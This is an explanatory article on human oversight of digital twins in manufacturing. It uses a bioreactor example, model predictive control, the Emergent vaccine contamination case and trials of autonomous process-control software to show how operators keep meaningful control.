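# Human oversight of digital twins in manufacturing

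## What a digital twin is and what its operator does

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, such as a pump, a reactor or a whole plant. It takes in data from that system as the system runs and informs decisions about it. Manufacturers use digital twins to estimate quantities their instruments cannot measure, to predict where a process is heading, to advise staff and, in some plants, to adjust the equipment directly. The operator runs the process during a shift, in the control room or on the plant floor. Human oversight of a digital twin means that the operator checks the model's output against the process and decides whether to follow, correct or switch off the model.

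### Models, shadows and twins

Engineers disagree on what counts as a digital twin. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, heard several definitions from specialists before settling on its own. Its report *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a twin as a virtual representation that mimics the structure, context and behavior of a system, is kept up to date with data from that system, can make predictions, and "informs decisions that realize value". The committee took most of this wording from a 2020 definition by an aerospace engineering society. It added the requirement of prediction and a sentence stating that two-way interaction between the model and the physical system is central.

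Sensor data correct the model, and the model's output in turn leads to a change in the physical system. The committee allows this change to happen automatically, through a person, or through a mixture of the two. The loop can be fast or slow. The committee's examples include a wind farm under real-time control and an aircraft engine with a model that engineers update after each flight.

The most common way of classifying these systems gives people a smaller role. Kritzinger and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and it depends only on which data links are automatic. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates it with a car. A design drawing is a digital model because it has no automatic link to any real vehicle. The dashboard display is a digital shadow because it automatically tracks the car's speed and mileage. A digital twin also needs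 an automatic link back, so that a change in the digital object changes the car.

Suppose software reads a plant's sensors, predicts trouble and tells an operator to close a valve, and the operator closes it. Taken literally, Kritzinger's scheme makes this a shadow, because nothing flows automatically from the software back to the plant. Liu and David (2026) take roughly the same view in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*. Their definition requires the ability to control the physical system, and they complain that people are too quick to call shadows twins. Bordeleau and van den Brand (2026) disagree in *Missing Dimensions*. They treat automated control as one possible service among several, and consider a system that monitors, simulates and supports operators' decisions to be fully a digital twin. *Digital Twins Need Feedback* (2026) rejects dashboards and stand-alone simulations,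 and requires a closed loop of sensing, prediction, action, measurement and update. A system seems to meet that requirement if an operator acts on its prediction and the effect shows up in the next readings.

This disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice. If only automatic feedback counts, a system becomes a proper twin only once it can do without its operator. *Digital Twin-based Control Co-Design of Full Vehicle Active Suspensions* (2025), which is about cars rather than factories, notes that in many practical cases human decision-makers close the loop and the twin works as a decision support system. The National Academies' definition covers both these systems and fully automatic ones, so it is more useful for a process plant.

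Liu and David report a finer classification by David and Bork. A human-supervised twin could control the equipment but is not permitted to. A human-actuated twin has no means of controlling the equipment and instead issues work instructions for people to carry out. Both types seem to be rare in the research literature, at least where several twins work together. *Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025), a review of 80 studies of such combinations, found fully autonomous twins in 66, human-supervised twins in four and human-actuated twins in three. The seven studies that involved people typically came from safety-critical settings. These counts cover publications across many fields, so they are better evidence of what researchers choose to build than of what plants run.

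### Where the idea came from

The idea of a digital twin predates the name. Liu and David trace it to the Apollo program, for which NASA envisioned simulators that would assess a spacecraft's health from a continuous stream of its data. In 2002, Michael Grieves showed an industry audience at the University of Michigan a slide about managing a product's information from design to disposal, with a real space, a virtual space and a link in each direction between them. According to Grieves and Vickers (2017), in *Digital Twin*, this scheme was called the Mirrored Spaces Model and the Information Mirroring Model before Grieves adopted the phrase that John Vickers of NASA used for it. A 2010 NASA roadmap then defined the term for aerospace as a simulation that would "mirror the life of its corresponding flying twin". Process engineers already used something similar, model predictive control, in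 which a controller repeatedly uses a model to choose its next moves.

Grieves and Vickers also classified twins by stage of the product's life. A prototype twin describes an unbuilt product in enough detail to build it. An instance twin is linked to one physical object for as long as the object lasts. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Shahab, Destro and Braatz, 2025) adds the aggregate twin, a set of instance twins that share data in real time. In a drug plant, the simulation engineers use to design a reactor is a prototype. Once the reactor exists and its sensors feed the model, the model is an instance. If it exchanges data with the twins of the purification equipment downstream, together they form an aggregate.

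A prototype twin has no physical counterpart to send it data, so it does not meet the National Academies' definition of a digital twin, although Shahab and colleagues count it as one. They also found that most published work on biopharmaceutical twins is still at the prototype stage. A model of a process that is not running needs nobody on shift to run it, and its builders can finish their work without meeting an operator.

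### One night at a bioreactor

An instance twin has an operator, and following a shift is the easiest way to see what that person does. The plant and numbers below are imaginary, but the equipment is familiar.

The plant makes a monoclonal antibody, a protein drug that binds to a specific target, for example on a cancer cell. Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells grow in a stirred tank, the bioreactor, and release the antibody into the liquid around them. In this fed-batch process, the operator adds nutrients during a run of about two weeks and harvests the antibody at the end.

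Probes report temperature, acidity and dissolved oxygen every few seconds, and simple automatic controllers keep each near its set value. The quantities that matter most for the product are harder to measure: how many cells are alive, how much antibody they have made, and whether it carries the right sugar groups, which affect how well and how safely the drug works. The traditional method, according to Shahab and colleagues, is to send a sample to a laboratory, and results can take hours or days.

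The twin shortens the wait by using an optical probe that measures how the liquid scatters laser light. Software converts the signal into concentrations of glucose, which the cells eat, and lactate, a waste product that harms them at high concentrations. The twin combines these readings with equations for cell growth to estimate what no instrument measures directly (engineers call such an estimate a soft sensor). It then runs the equations forward to predict the next day and recommends a feed rate. *A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Predictive Digital Twins of CHO Cell Culture* describes a real model of this kind, applied to 23 fed-batch cultures.

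At 2 a.m. on the sixth night, the lactate reading is 2.4 grams per liter, but the twin had predicted 1.5. The gap between them, called the residual, has been growing for three hours. An alarm sounds, and the twin recommends cutting the glucose feed by a fifth.

The operator can think of three explanations. The cells may be getting too much glucose. The oxygen probe may be reading too high, leaving the cells short of oxygen, which also makes them produce lactate. Or the lactate may be normal and the optical probe wrong. The twin's recommendation suits only the first case, so the operator looks for evidence from outside the twin. The acidity controller has been adding more alkali than usual since eleven o'clock, so the extra acid is probably real and the optical probe is probably fine. A second oxygen probe matches the first. But the scale under the feed tank shows that more liquid has left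 the tank than the pump's counter has recorded.

So the pump is delivering too much. This also explains why the prediction was off, since the twin calculates from the pump's counter. Accepting the recommendation would have helped for a while and left a faulty pump in charge of the feed. The operator pauses the feed, changes to the spare pump, sends a sample to the laboratory and enters the corrected feed history in the twin to see how the run should now develop. (At Sanofi's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, according to Drug Discovery News, operators similarly simulate process changes before they make them.)

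Shahab and colleagues cite research on how operators in such a situation notice a disturbance, set a goal, form hypotheses, and keep or drop each one depending on whether the process responds as expected. A mistake at any step can affect the process itself. Here the operator's most likely mistake was stopping at the first hypothesis, because the twin had already supplied the remedy for it.

### The operator's tasks

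Operators spend most of a shift monitoring. They compare trends with what is expected at that stage of the run and try to notice drift before it triggers an alarm. When alarms occur, the operator has to judge which need action now and which merely follow from another fault. The operator also diagnoses the causes of faults and intervenes by entering a new set value, switching equipment, putting a controller on manual or stopping the run.

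Start-up and shutdown need more hands-on work than steady running. Operators often switch between manual and automatic modes in these phases, as Shahab and colleagues note, and have to keep track of which mode each piece of equipment is in.

The operator also keeps records. Drug manufacturers must follow good manufacturing practice, the rules that regulators enforce for making medicines, and every departure from the approved conditions needs a written explanation on file. Shahab and colleagues put the average cost of a deviation at $25,000 to $55,000, and at more than $1 million in some cases where the company loses product. Weeks later, other people will use the night operator's notes on the pump to help decide whether the batch can go to patients.

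People other than the operator do some of the human work on a twin. The National Academies also count choosing the sensors and managing the underlying models as human roles, which engineers usually fill during the day. For example, someone decided that the twin should rely on the pump's counter rather than the scale. An operator on the night shift has to work with that decision and probably cannot change it.

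How much the operator decides depends on the plant. Shahab and colleagues write that biopharmaceutical plants routinely automate temperature control but have historically not used automatic feedback to control product quality, so a person has to act on the quality measurements. In *Conceptual Architecture of Digital Twins with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023), Kim, Bajestani and colleagues point out that many newer manufacturing processes, including the form of metal 3D printing they study, are not fully automated and still require people.

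### In the loop, on the loop, and aware of the situation

A human is in the loop when the system waits for a person's decision before acting. The bioreactor's operator was in the loop because the twin only recommended a lower feed rate, and the rate stayed the same until the operator chose. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the bioreactor had been set up that way, the twin would have cut the feed rate by a fifth at two o'clock, and the operator could have reversed the change.

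When an operator in the loop is busy elsewhere, the twin's advice has no effect, which is bad if the advice is right and urgent. When a busy operator is on the loop, the advice takes effect anyway, which is bad if it is wrong, so neither arrangement is safer in general. The National Academies treat the choice of role as an early design decision, because the operator's responsibilities help determine which data the system must deliver, how often, and how much uncertainty is tolerable.

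In either position the operator needs situation awareness: perceiving what the process is doing, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. At the bioreactor, the operator had to see that lactate and alkali use were both up, connect them to the pump, and realize that several more hours of alkali would make the liquid too salty for the cells, so the repair could not wait for the day shift. A twin can help with all three steps, but the operator may remain unaware if its correct prediction is on a screen that nobody has open. The National Academies note that little research exists on how the content and form of a twin's output affect people's decisions.

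### Four conditions for meaningful control

An operator can be in the loop and approve every recommendation without having any influence on the batch. From here on, "meaningful control" means having the authority, information, time and skill to change the outcome. An operator can lack any one of these while having the other three, as the following examples from the same bioreactor show.

An operator may find the faulty pump but lack the authority to change the feed settings, because the approved recipe locks them and the only engineer who can unlock them starts work at eight. The cells are overfed for another six hours until the engineer arrives.

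An operator may be free to accept or reject any recommendation but lack the information to judge it. If the screen shows only the proposed feed rate and two buttons, with no lactate trend or scale reading, an operator who presses "accept" is guessing that the twin is right.

Operators have the least time to correct a twin's mistake when it affects oxygen. A dense culture can use up its dissolved oxygen within minutes. If a twin with direct control of the gas supply turns it down by mistake, an operator who is at the far end of the building when the alarm sounds may return to a dying culture, despite having full permission to override the twin and knowing exactly what to do.

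Lack of skill is harder to spot from outside. An operator may have the readings, the permission and a free hour, but have learned the job with the twin and never had to work out a feed rate without it. This operator may not know that a lack of oxygen also raises lactate, and so would have no reason to look at the second probe.

Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. Every extra trend on the screen takes time to read, and requiring a second person to confirm each change adds a check on skill but slows the response. The time an operator has therefore depends partly on the process and partly on the steps required before acting.

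## Why operators are left out of the design

An operator's authority, information, time and skill depend heavily on choices engineers make before the operator first sees the twin. The engineers decide which settings the recipe locks, what the screen shows and how far the model may act alone. Several groups of researchers have reviewed the published work on such systems, and most found little about operators.

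### What the reviews found

Shahab and two colleagues sorted the literature on biopharmaceutical twins by subject (process models, real-time measurement, fault detection and control) and by stage, from prototypes to twins of running processes. They concluded that this work concentrates on technology and often leaves out the operators who will use it. They describe no search procedure and give no count of papers, so this is the judgment of specialists, not a measurement. It is more credible because it is partly self-criticism, since Richard Braatz, one of the three, builds such models, including a neural network that predicts which sugar groups CHO cells attach to proteins.

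Krupas, Kajati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Human-Centric Digital Twin for Human–Machine Collaboration*, found 29 review articles that connected digital twins with people, and compared the 20 closest to their subject. They report that most other reviews of digital twins barely address human factors or ignore them. They also mapped the keywords of 422 articles on twins and people, and the largest topic was human–robot collaboration. Much of the research that includes people is therefore about working beside a robot arm, which is of limited use to an operator in a control room. Palmer, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *The Need for a Symbiotic Interface for a Digital Twin*, also found very little research on how people think and decide when they work with a twin.

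The European Commission promotes Industry 5.0, a vision of manufacturing that puts workers' needs at the center. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) reviewed research progress towards this vision. They searched five databases for work published from 2018 to 2026 and selected a core of 39 papers. They found no publicly documented system, validated in industry, that estimates a worker's fatigue or mental load from sensors, adjusts the schedule or the division of tasks accordingly, and lets the worker respond.

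Researchers have found systems that account for operators only in part. One platform combines workers' physiological data with production data, but only for managers to study afterwards. Some robots adapt their own movements to a person's mental load but don't change anyone's schedule. One controller changes the workflow in real time and lets a person override it, but it uses data only on the state of the machines and workpieces.

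This is weaker evidence about process plants than it may appear, because an operator could oversee a reactor's twin well without anyone measuring the operator's fatigue. More relevantly, Pereira and colleagues found hardly any systems in which workers could respond to automated decisions about their work.

*Human-centred AI in industry 5.0* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 67 articles and found too little research on workers' trust in AI, autonomy, motivation and stress. It also found that the studies that collect data use different theories and variables from the ones that propose ideas. That leaves many of the proposals untested.

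Of these groups, only Clemmensen, Moghaddam and Nørbjerg (2025) asked people in industry. For *Cyber-physical Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, they reviewed 60 papers on the social and organizational side of systems that join software to physical equipment, then interviewed industry experts. The experts agreed with some of the literature but differed fundamentally from other parts of it. According to Pereira and colleagues, the differences concern trust, oversight and control, the subjects an engineer would most need help with. Clemmensen and colleagues concluded that industry experts cannot use this literature effectively until researchers develop it further, so an engineer who wanted to include operators might find little practical guidance.

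### What happens in plants

Reviews of published papers cannot show what companies do in private, and the review by Pereira and colleagues explicitly excludes proprietary systems. A software vendor that spends months improving a screen with operators has little reason to write an academic paper about it, and a company whose operators ignore its expensive digital twin has even less. Industrial practice could be better or worse than the literature suggests.

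Field evidence of users shaping a design is scarce, but Shahab and colleagues describe one case from biopharmaceutical quality control. Developers were building a machine-learning tool to predict how long a process would take. Production planners told them the first version was unintuitive and required a manual. The developers then built more prototypes until they had one that people learned more easily. A laboratory engineer also stressed the need to understand the model, and users came to trust it partly by discussing its components and how it calculated the times.

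These users were planners and laboratory staff, and the tool forecast times rather than controlling equipment. The case is good evidence that users notice problems developers miss, but weaker evidence about operators on a night shift, who have less time to learn a confusing screen and face worse consequences if they misread it.

*A Human Digital-Twin-Based Framework Driving Human Centricity towards Industry 5.0* (Modoni and Sacco, 2023) starts from problems at an Italian furniture factory. Its workers knew only particular stations, so they could not easily replace one another, and they had to check paper instructions before each new assembly. The framework adds digital replicas of the workers to the factory's twin, but including workers in the model does not by itself give them a say in how it works.

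### How the omission comes about

Pereira and colleagues give three reasons why worker sensing and scheduling remain apart: separate disciplines, optimizers that need fixed inputs, and the difficulty of running trials. All three plausibly apply to process twins too, but nobody seems to have tested which causes matter most.

Operators are left out partly because one of the original motivations for digital twins, according to Modoni and Sacco, was to have a system that monitors equipment and corrects it without human intervention. Grieves, however, described the twin as a support for human thinking and collaboration. Palmer and colleagues observe that later definitions left out this human role. A draft international standard, for example, mentioned only a physical entity, its digital representation and the data connections that keep the two synchronized.

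Most biopharmaceutical twins are still prototypes, so they have no operators yet for their builders to consult. But the builders' choices will constrain later operators. Once the prototype becomes the twin of a running process, undoing a choice such as relying on the pump's counter may mean rebuilding and revalidating the model. The lack of an operator does not fully justify leaving operators out of the design, because most companies that plan a new bioreactor already employ people who run an old one. The modeler could ask them which instruments they distrust.

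Modeling and the study of human work also belong to different disciplines. Research on monitoring workers comes from biomedical engineering, human factors and computer vision, while research on scheduling comes from industrial engineering and management science. Pereira and colleagues cite a review that found papers on human-centered production in 19 journals, none of which had published more than three. The subject is scattered, though the researchers may still talk to each other. As a result, a chemical engineer can probably publish a good digital twin model without a reviewer asking who will use it.

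It is harder to document what such reviewers do ask for, but the results that papers report suggest that prediction error matters a great deal. Shahab and colleagues describe a model that combines equations with a neural network. Its developers tested it on data from 81 fed-batch runs. When they trained it on runs that had made little antibody and tested it on more productive ones, its error grew by only 5–10%, while the error of purely statistical models grew by 50–80%. This result is valuable because manufacturers hope to improve on their past batches, and researchers can get it from stored data without involving an operator.

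Average error can hide what matters most to the person on shift. The usual measure is the root-mean-square error: square each gap between prediction and measurement, average the squares and take the square root. Suppose a twin's lactate prediction is off by 0.1 grams per liter in 99 readings out of 100, and by 2 grams per liter in the remaining one. Its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{99 \times 0.1^2 + 2^2}{100}} \approx 0.22.$$

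A twin that always reads 0.22 too high can get the same score as one that makes 99 good predictions and then one large error. An operator can learn to subtract 0.22 from every reading. The single large error is more dangerous, because after so many good predictions the operator has good reason to believe the next one.

Optimizers, the programs that search for the best schedule or control move, work most easily with fixed inputs, but people vary. A typical scheduling model assigns each worker a constant rate, whereas a sensor's estimate of fatigue is noisy, uncertain and specific to one person. Even a system that considers fatigue when dividing tasks between a person and a robot uses a fatigue curve that its designers set in advance. However, Pereira and colleagues cite a simulation study by Thürer and others, which found that ignoring workers' slump after a spell of fast work makes a whole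 workshop less efficient.

In a process plant, the corresponding difficulty is how long an operator takes to respond. Engineers can look up a pump's maximum flow and enter it as a limit in a model predictive controller. But the time an operator takes to notice an alarm, walk to the bioreactor and work out what is wrong changes from night to night. Engineers could use methods for optimizing under uncertainty to include a range of response times, but it is simpler to build a controller that assumes nobody is there.

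Finally, trials with operators need access to a working plant, instruments from several disciplines and enough willing participants. A plant manager has good reasons to refuse, because testing whether operators catch a wrong prediction would require researchers to make the twin wrong during a real batch. Even an ordinary deviation costs tens of thousands of dollars. Field studies do happen, and one group that Pereira and colleagues cite put wearable sensors on 43 workers in a real manufacturing environment and predicted their fatigue. However, the dashboard could not turn a prediction into an instruction that a worker or scheduler could act on.

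These causes reinforce each other. Without trials, modelers have no data on how operators respond to a twin, so they have nothing about operators to put in the optimizer.

### The case for designing people out

One can also argue that operators should be left out. People get tired, skip steps and misread labels, while a controller does the same thing the same way every time. Shahab and colleagues cite a survey by BioPhorum, an association of drug manufacturers, in which human error accounted for about 50% of deviations in biopharmaceutical processes. If that is correct, each task a company hands over to a reliable machine removes an opportunity for an expensive mistake. On this view, companies would do better to make the twin less dependent on operators than to fit operators into it.

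The survey figure supports this less firmly than it seems to. It comes from a 2015 article, and Shahab and colleagues use it to illustrate a majority, though it is only about half. Nobody counts the deviations that operators prevent, so the figure cannot show whether a plant would have fewer deviations without its operators. It also depends on what investigators choose to call human error.

In early 2021, the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's coronavirus vaccine. Press coverage at the time blamed human error. Shahab and colleagues use the case to show how costly such errors can be: it cost the company $180 million, and its share price fell 37%.

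### What investigators found at Emergent

Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore was making vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. Each vaccine used a modified virus, and the two viruses had to stay apart. In March 2021, testing showed that AstraZeneca's virus had contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson product. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, attributed the contamination to a mix-up of ingredients.

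Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, visited the following month and reviewed weeks of security footage and door records. They listed nine observations on a form that the US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis later published. Such observations are the inspectors' own and not a final ruling by the agency.

The inspectors found an operator who could have carried the virus across. On February 4, this operator entered the production area for one vaccine, weighed ingredients for the other, and then loaded materials into the second vaccine's bioreactor, with no record of showering or changing protective clothing in between. The ingredients went into a growth medium that Emergent thought was the most probable source of the contamination, but Emergent had not considered this operator in its investigation. An investigator could have attributed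 the contamination to human error on this evidence and looked no further.

Given the same records, that explanation looks incomplete. Another employee had entered both areas on 19 days and logged one shower. In the second half of January, about 14 people entered both areas on the same day, and none logged a shower. When so many people skip a step, it is more useful to ask why the plant allowed it.

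Part of the problem was that the building's decontamination equipment was too small and too scarce to treat the waste promptly. Nobody had assessed this capacity before the plant took on one of the vaccines. Staff were allowed to dispose of potentially contaminated waste untreated, although the written procedure required treatment. They carried unsealed bags of it through a warehouse where ingredients for the other vaccine were stored.

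The inspectors also saw employees drag containers of ingredients across the floor without disinfecting the undersides, and listed this as a failure to follow procedure. Elsewhere on the form, they treated much the same act as a fault in the building, noting that employees had to push and pull large containers by hand because the doorways were too small for a pallet jack.

Managers had known about many of the problems. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, was written by Democratic majority staff but relies largely on the companies' own emails and audits. In April 2020, the FDA found deficiencies in staff training and in the separation of work areas. In June, Johnson & Johnson's auditors found the plant's strategy for controlling virus contamination deficient, and an earlier subcommittee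 memo shows that inspectors that month called for "extensive training of personnel". The executive in charge of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement". In July, Emergent finalized contracts worth $482 million and $174 million.

Emergent told the government that summer that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. The plant's senior director of quality changed twice between August 2020 and April 2021. In November 2020, an outside consultant warned the company "very loudly" that work at the plant broke manufacturing rules. Three months later, according to a consultant's email, employees removed quality warning tags from two containers about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the site, and put them back that evening. KFF Health News noted that a company spokesman responded to the report by saying Emergent had been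 forthcoming with the FDA. After the April inspection, Emergent had promised the agency a plan with stronger contamination controls.

The loss was also far larger than 15 million doses. The staff report put it at about 390 million by May 2022, and in August the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis raised the total to 525 million. These figures include batches spoiled by microbes and 60 million doses that expired in quarantine, so the mixing of the two viruses caused only part of the loss.

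The Emergent case gives some support to designing people out. People walking and carrying things between the two areas were a plausible route for the virus, and sealed transfer equipment or separate buildings would have given them fewer chances to spread it. But those are changes to the plant. A digital twin of the bioreactor works from readings such as temperature, acidity and oxygen, and would have had no data on an unsealed bag in the warehouse. Several people had foreseen problems. The consultant had the information and skill to recognize the risk, but the decision to continue was the company's.

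This case shows how much the label "human error" can leave out when an investigation ends with the last person to touch the product. A single case cannot establish how many of the deviations in BioPhorum's survey have a similar history.

### What automation leaves to people

Taking the operator out of a task also creates new sources of error. Shahab and colleagues point out that automated systems can misinterpret data, run with the wrong configuration or encounter situations their designers didn't foresee. People write the software, set the limits and maintain the sensors, so some of the human error shifts from operators to engineers. Accidents involving human error still occur in industries that automated long ago.

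The operator's remaining work also becomes harder. If a system handles every ordinary situation, the operator steps in only when it fails, often when the process is already in trouble. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Because such interventions are rare, the operator may not know what kind of failure it is. Shahab and colleagues mention that an operator could confuse a malfunction with a cyberattack. This matters because an operator may want to keep a faulty system running in manual mode but disconnect one that an intruder controls.

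Some tasks should still be automated. Drug plants already leave temperature control to machines, and few operators would want to adjust a heating valve all night. The argument about human error is strongest for repetitive tasks like this one, where engineers can anticipate nearly everything that might happen. It is no reason to ignore the operator when designing the rest. If people are involved in half of all deviations, a design team that never studies how they work is neglecting half of its problem. For example, a team that automates the feed to a bioreactor still has to decide what the operator will see and may do when the pump's counter and the scale give different readings.

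## How decisions are divided between the twin and the operator

When the pump's counter and the scale disagree, a person or a machine has to collect both readings, work out which is wrong, choose a feed rate and adjust the pump. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four such stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can be fully manual, fully automatic or anywhere in between, independently of the others. An older ten-level scale gave a whole system a single grade, which poorly describes a plant where machines take nearly all the readings and people make nearly all the decisions.

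### One bioreactor, three arrangements

The bioreactor from the night shift could have a twin that only displays its results, one that recommends a feed rate, or one that changes the feed on its own.

| Stage | The twin displays | The twin recommends | The twin acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Probes report; operator takes samples | Probes report; operator takes samples | Probes report; operator takes samples |
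| Analyzing | Twin estimates lactate; operator looks for the cause | Twin estimates lactate and assumes a cause; operator may check it | Twin estimates lactate and assumes a cause |
| Deciding | Operator chooses a feed rate | Twin proposes a rate; operator chooses | Twin chooses |
| Acting | Operator changes the feed | Operator changes the feed | Twin changes the feed; operator can reverse it |

The first stage is usually the least controversial to automate. Goffi, Tremblay and Oakes (2025), in *Engineering a Digital Twin for the Monitoring and Control of Beer Fermentation*, describe a twin that samples beer continually and cuts the time staff spend on manual sampling by 91%. But a brewer who draws a sample by hand also sees and smells the beer, and those observations may be lost when sampling is automated.

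When a twin goes from displaying data to recommending an action, its recommendation contains a diagnosis, as its advice about the feed did. The operator still makes the decision, but has to infer the diagnosis from the remedy before checking it. A twin could instead automate more of the analysis and leave the decision entirely to the operator. It would show that lactate is 0.9 grams per liter above the prediction, list the causes that fit, and name the reading that would distinguish them. This display takes longer to read, so it suits a feed problem better than a loss of oxygen.

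How much of the operator's decision-making a recommendation replaces also depends on what it covers. *A digital shadow of CAR T cell expansion in a perfusion bioreactor* describes a model that helps staff decide when to harvest a patient's own immune cells, which a manufacturer has modified to attack cancer. Cells from different patients grow differently, so a fixed schedule works poorly for some patients. The advice covers one decision near the end of the run, and staff have time to check it against a cell count.

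When the twin acts, the operator can supervise it only if its decisions are visible. *Human in the Loop* (Turner, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of an automated system that NASA used to operate satellites. The system needed significant human intervention, but the people intervening could not inspect its lower-level decisions.

*Human-in-Loop (2023)*, a review of smart manufacturing, argues that an operator who only approves the software's choices or sets its limits is not fully in the loop. This definition is stricter than the usual one and closer to meaningful control, though setting limits can be a powerful form of control if the operator understands what the limits do.

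The four stages are better for describing an arrangement than for predicting how well it will work. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems that designers of real plants face. An engineer can therefore use the table to find jobs that nobody has assigned, but it does not show whether one column is safer than another.

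### How model predictive control chooses a move

Model predictive control is the most established way for a model to act on a process. At regular intervals, the controller

1. takes the latest measurements and estimates the current state of the process;
2. uses the model to forecast what would happen under many possible sequences of moves;
3. picks the sequence with the lowest score that stays within the limits;
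4. makes only the first move of that sequence, then waits for new measurements and starts again.

The last step gives the method its other name, receding horizon control. A controller that plans three days ahead will discard the rest of today's plan tomorrow and make a new one for the next three days.

A common form of the score is

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\hat y_{t+j}-y_{\text{target}}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\left(\Delta u_{t+j}\right)^2.$$

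Here $\hat y_{t+j}$ is the forecast $j$ steps ahead, $\Delta u$ is a change in a setting such as the feed rate, and $N$ is the number of steps the forecast covers. The first sum penalizes distance from the target. Squaring makes one large miss count more than several small ones that add up to the same total. The second sum penalizes abrupt changes in the setting, and engineers choose the weight $\lambda$ to control the size of that penalty.

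Suppose the model forecasts 6 grams of glucose per liter tomorrow if the feed stays as it is, and the target is 4. Each milliliter per hour taken off the feed lowers tomorrow's glucose by 0.5. Looking one day ahead, the controller minimizes

$$J=(2+0.5\,\Delta u)^2+\lambda(\Delta u)^2.$$

With $\lambda=0$, the twin cuts the feed by 4 milliliters per hour, and the predicted concentration is exactly on target. With $\lambda=0.25$, it cuts the feed by only 2 milliliters per hour, and the predicted concentration is 5 grams per liter. If the operator also forbids cuts of more than 1.5 milliliters per hour in a day, the twin cuts by 1.5, and the prediction is 5.25 grams per liter.

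The operator can usually change the controller's target, limits and mode. The limits can apply to the settings or to the process itself, such as "never let glucose fall below 2". The operator can hold the feed constant by setting its upper and lower limits to the same value, while the controller keeps managing temperature and stirring. In manual mode, the operator sets the pump rate. When the operator switches back to automatic, a well-designed controller starts from the rate the operator chose, while a badly designed one jumps to the rate it calculates. Some operators switch off a controller whose moves they don't understand.

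An operator who believes the model is wrong can restrict or disconnect it, but engineers normally control the model and $\lambda$. The controller may also use a different model from the one the operator sees. The National Academies found that detailed, trusted models are often too slow for real-time decisions, so engineers replace them with simpler approximations. An operator who tests a change in the detailed simulation may therefore get a different forecast from the one the controller is using.

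Repeated correction makes this kind of control robust, but automatic control can also hide faults, as Bainbridge noted in 1983. If the pump delivers too much, the next day's glucose is above the forecast and the controller reduces the feed again. After a few corrections, glucose is on target but the pump is still broken. The remaining evidence is a feed setting that is unusually low for the number of cells, so an operator has to watch what the controller is doing as well as the quantity it controls.

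In drug manufacturing, most of this is still research. Shahab and colleagues describe a controller that adjusts stirring, oxygen and feed to steer the amount of antibody and its sugar groups. They also outline the FDA's three levels of quality control. The lowest relies on testing the finished product, and the highest on real-time measurement with automatic adjustment. They report that the industry has not widely adopted the highest level.

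### Software that runs the process

In early 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let an AI program control part of a distillation plant for 35 days. The program had learned by trial and error in a simulator. It took over valves that experienced staff had been adjusting by hand because conventional automatic control, including model predictive control, had not worked. The trial is an early example of an AI program taking over decisions from operators, not just from an older controller.

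The best-documented recent case from antibody production is an experiment by Merck and the software company DataHow. It used perfusion, in which fresh liquid flows continuously through the bioreactor while the cells stay inside. *Self-Driving Development of Perfusion Processes for Monoclonal Antibody Production* (Müller, Vuillemin and colleagues, 2024) first described the experiment as 27 days of operation by an autonomous software agent. The journal version of the same title (Gadiyar, Müller and colleagues, 2025) attributes 20 of the 27 days of operation to the software.

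The team first trained a model on 24 runs with one line of CHO cells. It then gave the software control of five quarter-liter bioreactors, most of them growing a second line that was not in the training data. Staff sampled the cultures once a day. The software retrained the model on the results and searched for the settings that would bring the cultures closest to a target over the next three days. The users chose the target, the settings the software could vary and the range for each. For example, they capped the stirring speed at 1,050 revolutions per minute, below the 1,400 they had tried in the training runs, because faster stirring harmed the cells.

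In one bioreactor, the software had to get living cells to fill 30% of the volume, when ordinary runs stayed below 20%. It reached that target, mainly by replacing the liquid faster. In another, with the unfamiliar cells, it had to keep 98% of them alive. It changed the temperature and flow widely until day 14, and survival improved beyond that of three comparison bioreactors only after day 15, when the software had retrained on the results. The team also injected ammonium, a waste product, as a test, and the software responded by adding more of a nutrient that reduces ammonium.

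This is a promising result from a handful of very small tanks. The score the software minimized had no penalty on abrupt moves, and adding one might have reduced the early swings. It might also have slowed the learning, since the model learned about the new cells from their reactions. Such swings are acceptable in a development laboratory but probably not in a batch meant for patients.

The experiment was also less autonomous than its title suggests, because a person had to validate changes to the settings. Gadiyar and colleagues do not report how often that person refused a change, so readers cannot tell whether the check had any effect. With one decision a day, the person did have hours to review the forecast, its uncertainty range and the record of past predictions, all of which the interface displayed.

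The software also did not control the quality of the antibody. Laboratory results for properties such as the sugar groups can take weeks, so the optimizer had no quality measurement to use as a target. Only the limits chosen by people could have prevented it from using a setting that increased the number of cells but spoiled the product.

A competing system is harder to check. European Pharmaceutical Review, citing a 2025 conference poster, reports that a model from Sartorius, a maker of bioreactors, now runs an autonomous CHO perfusion process. In the model, slow growth results from cellular waste that no instrument measures. Lactate and ammonia, which operators would normally look at, did not correlate with growth, so an operator who checked the controller's moves against those two readings would be checking the wrong things.

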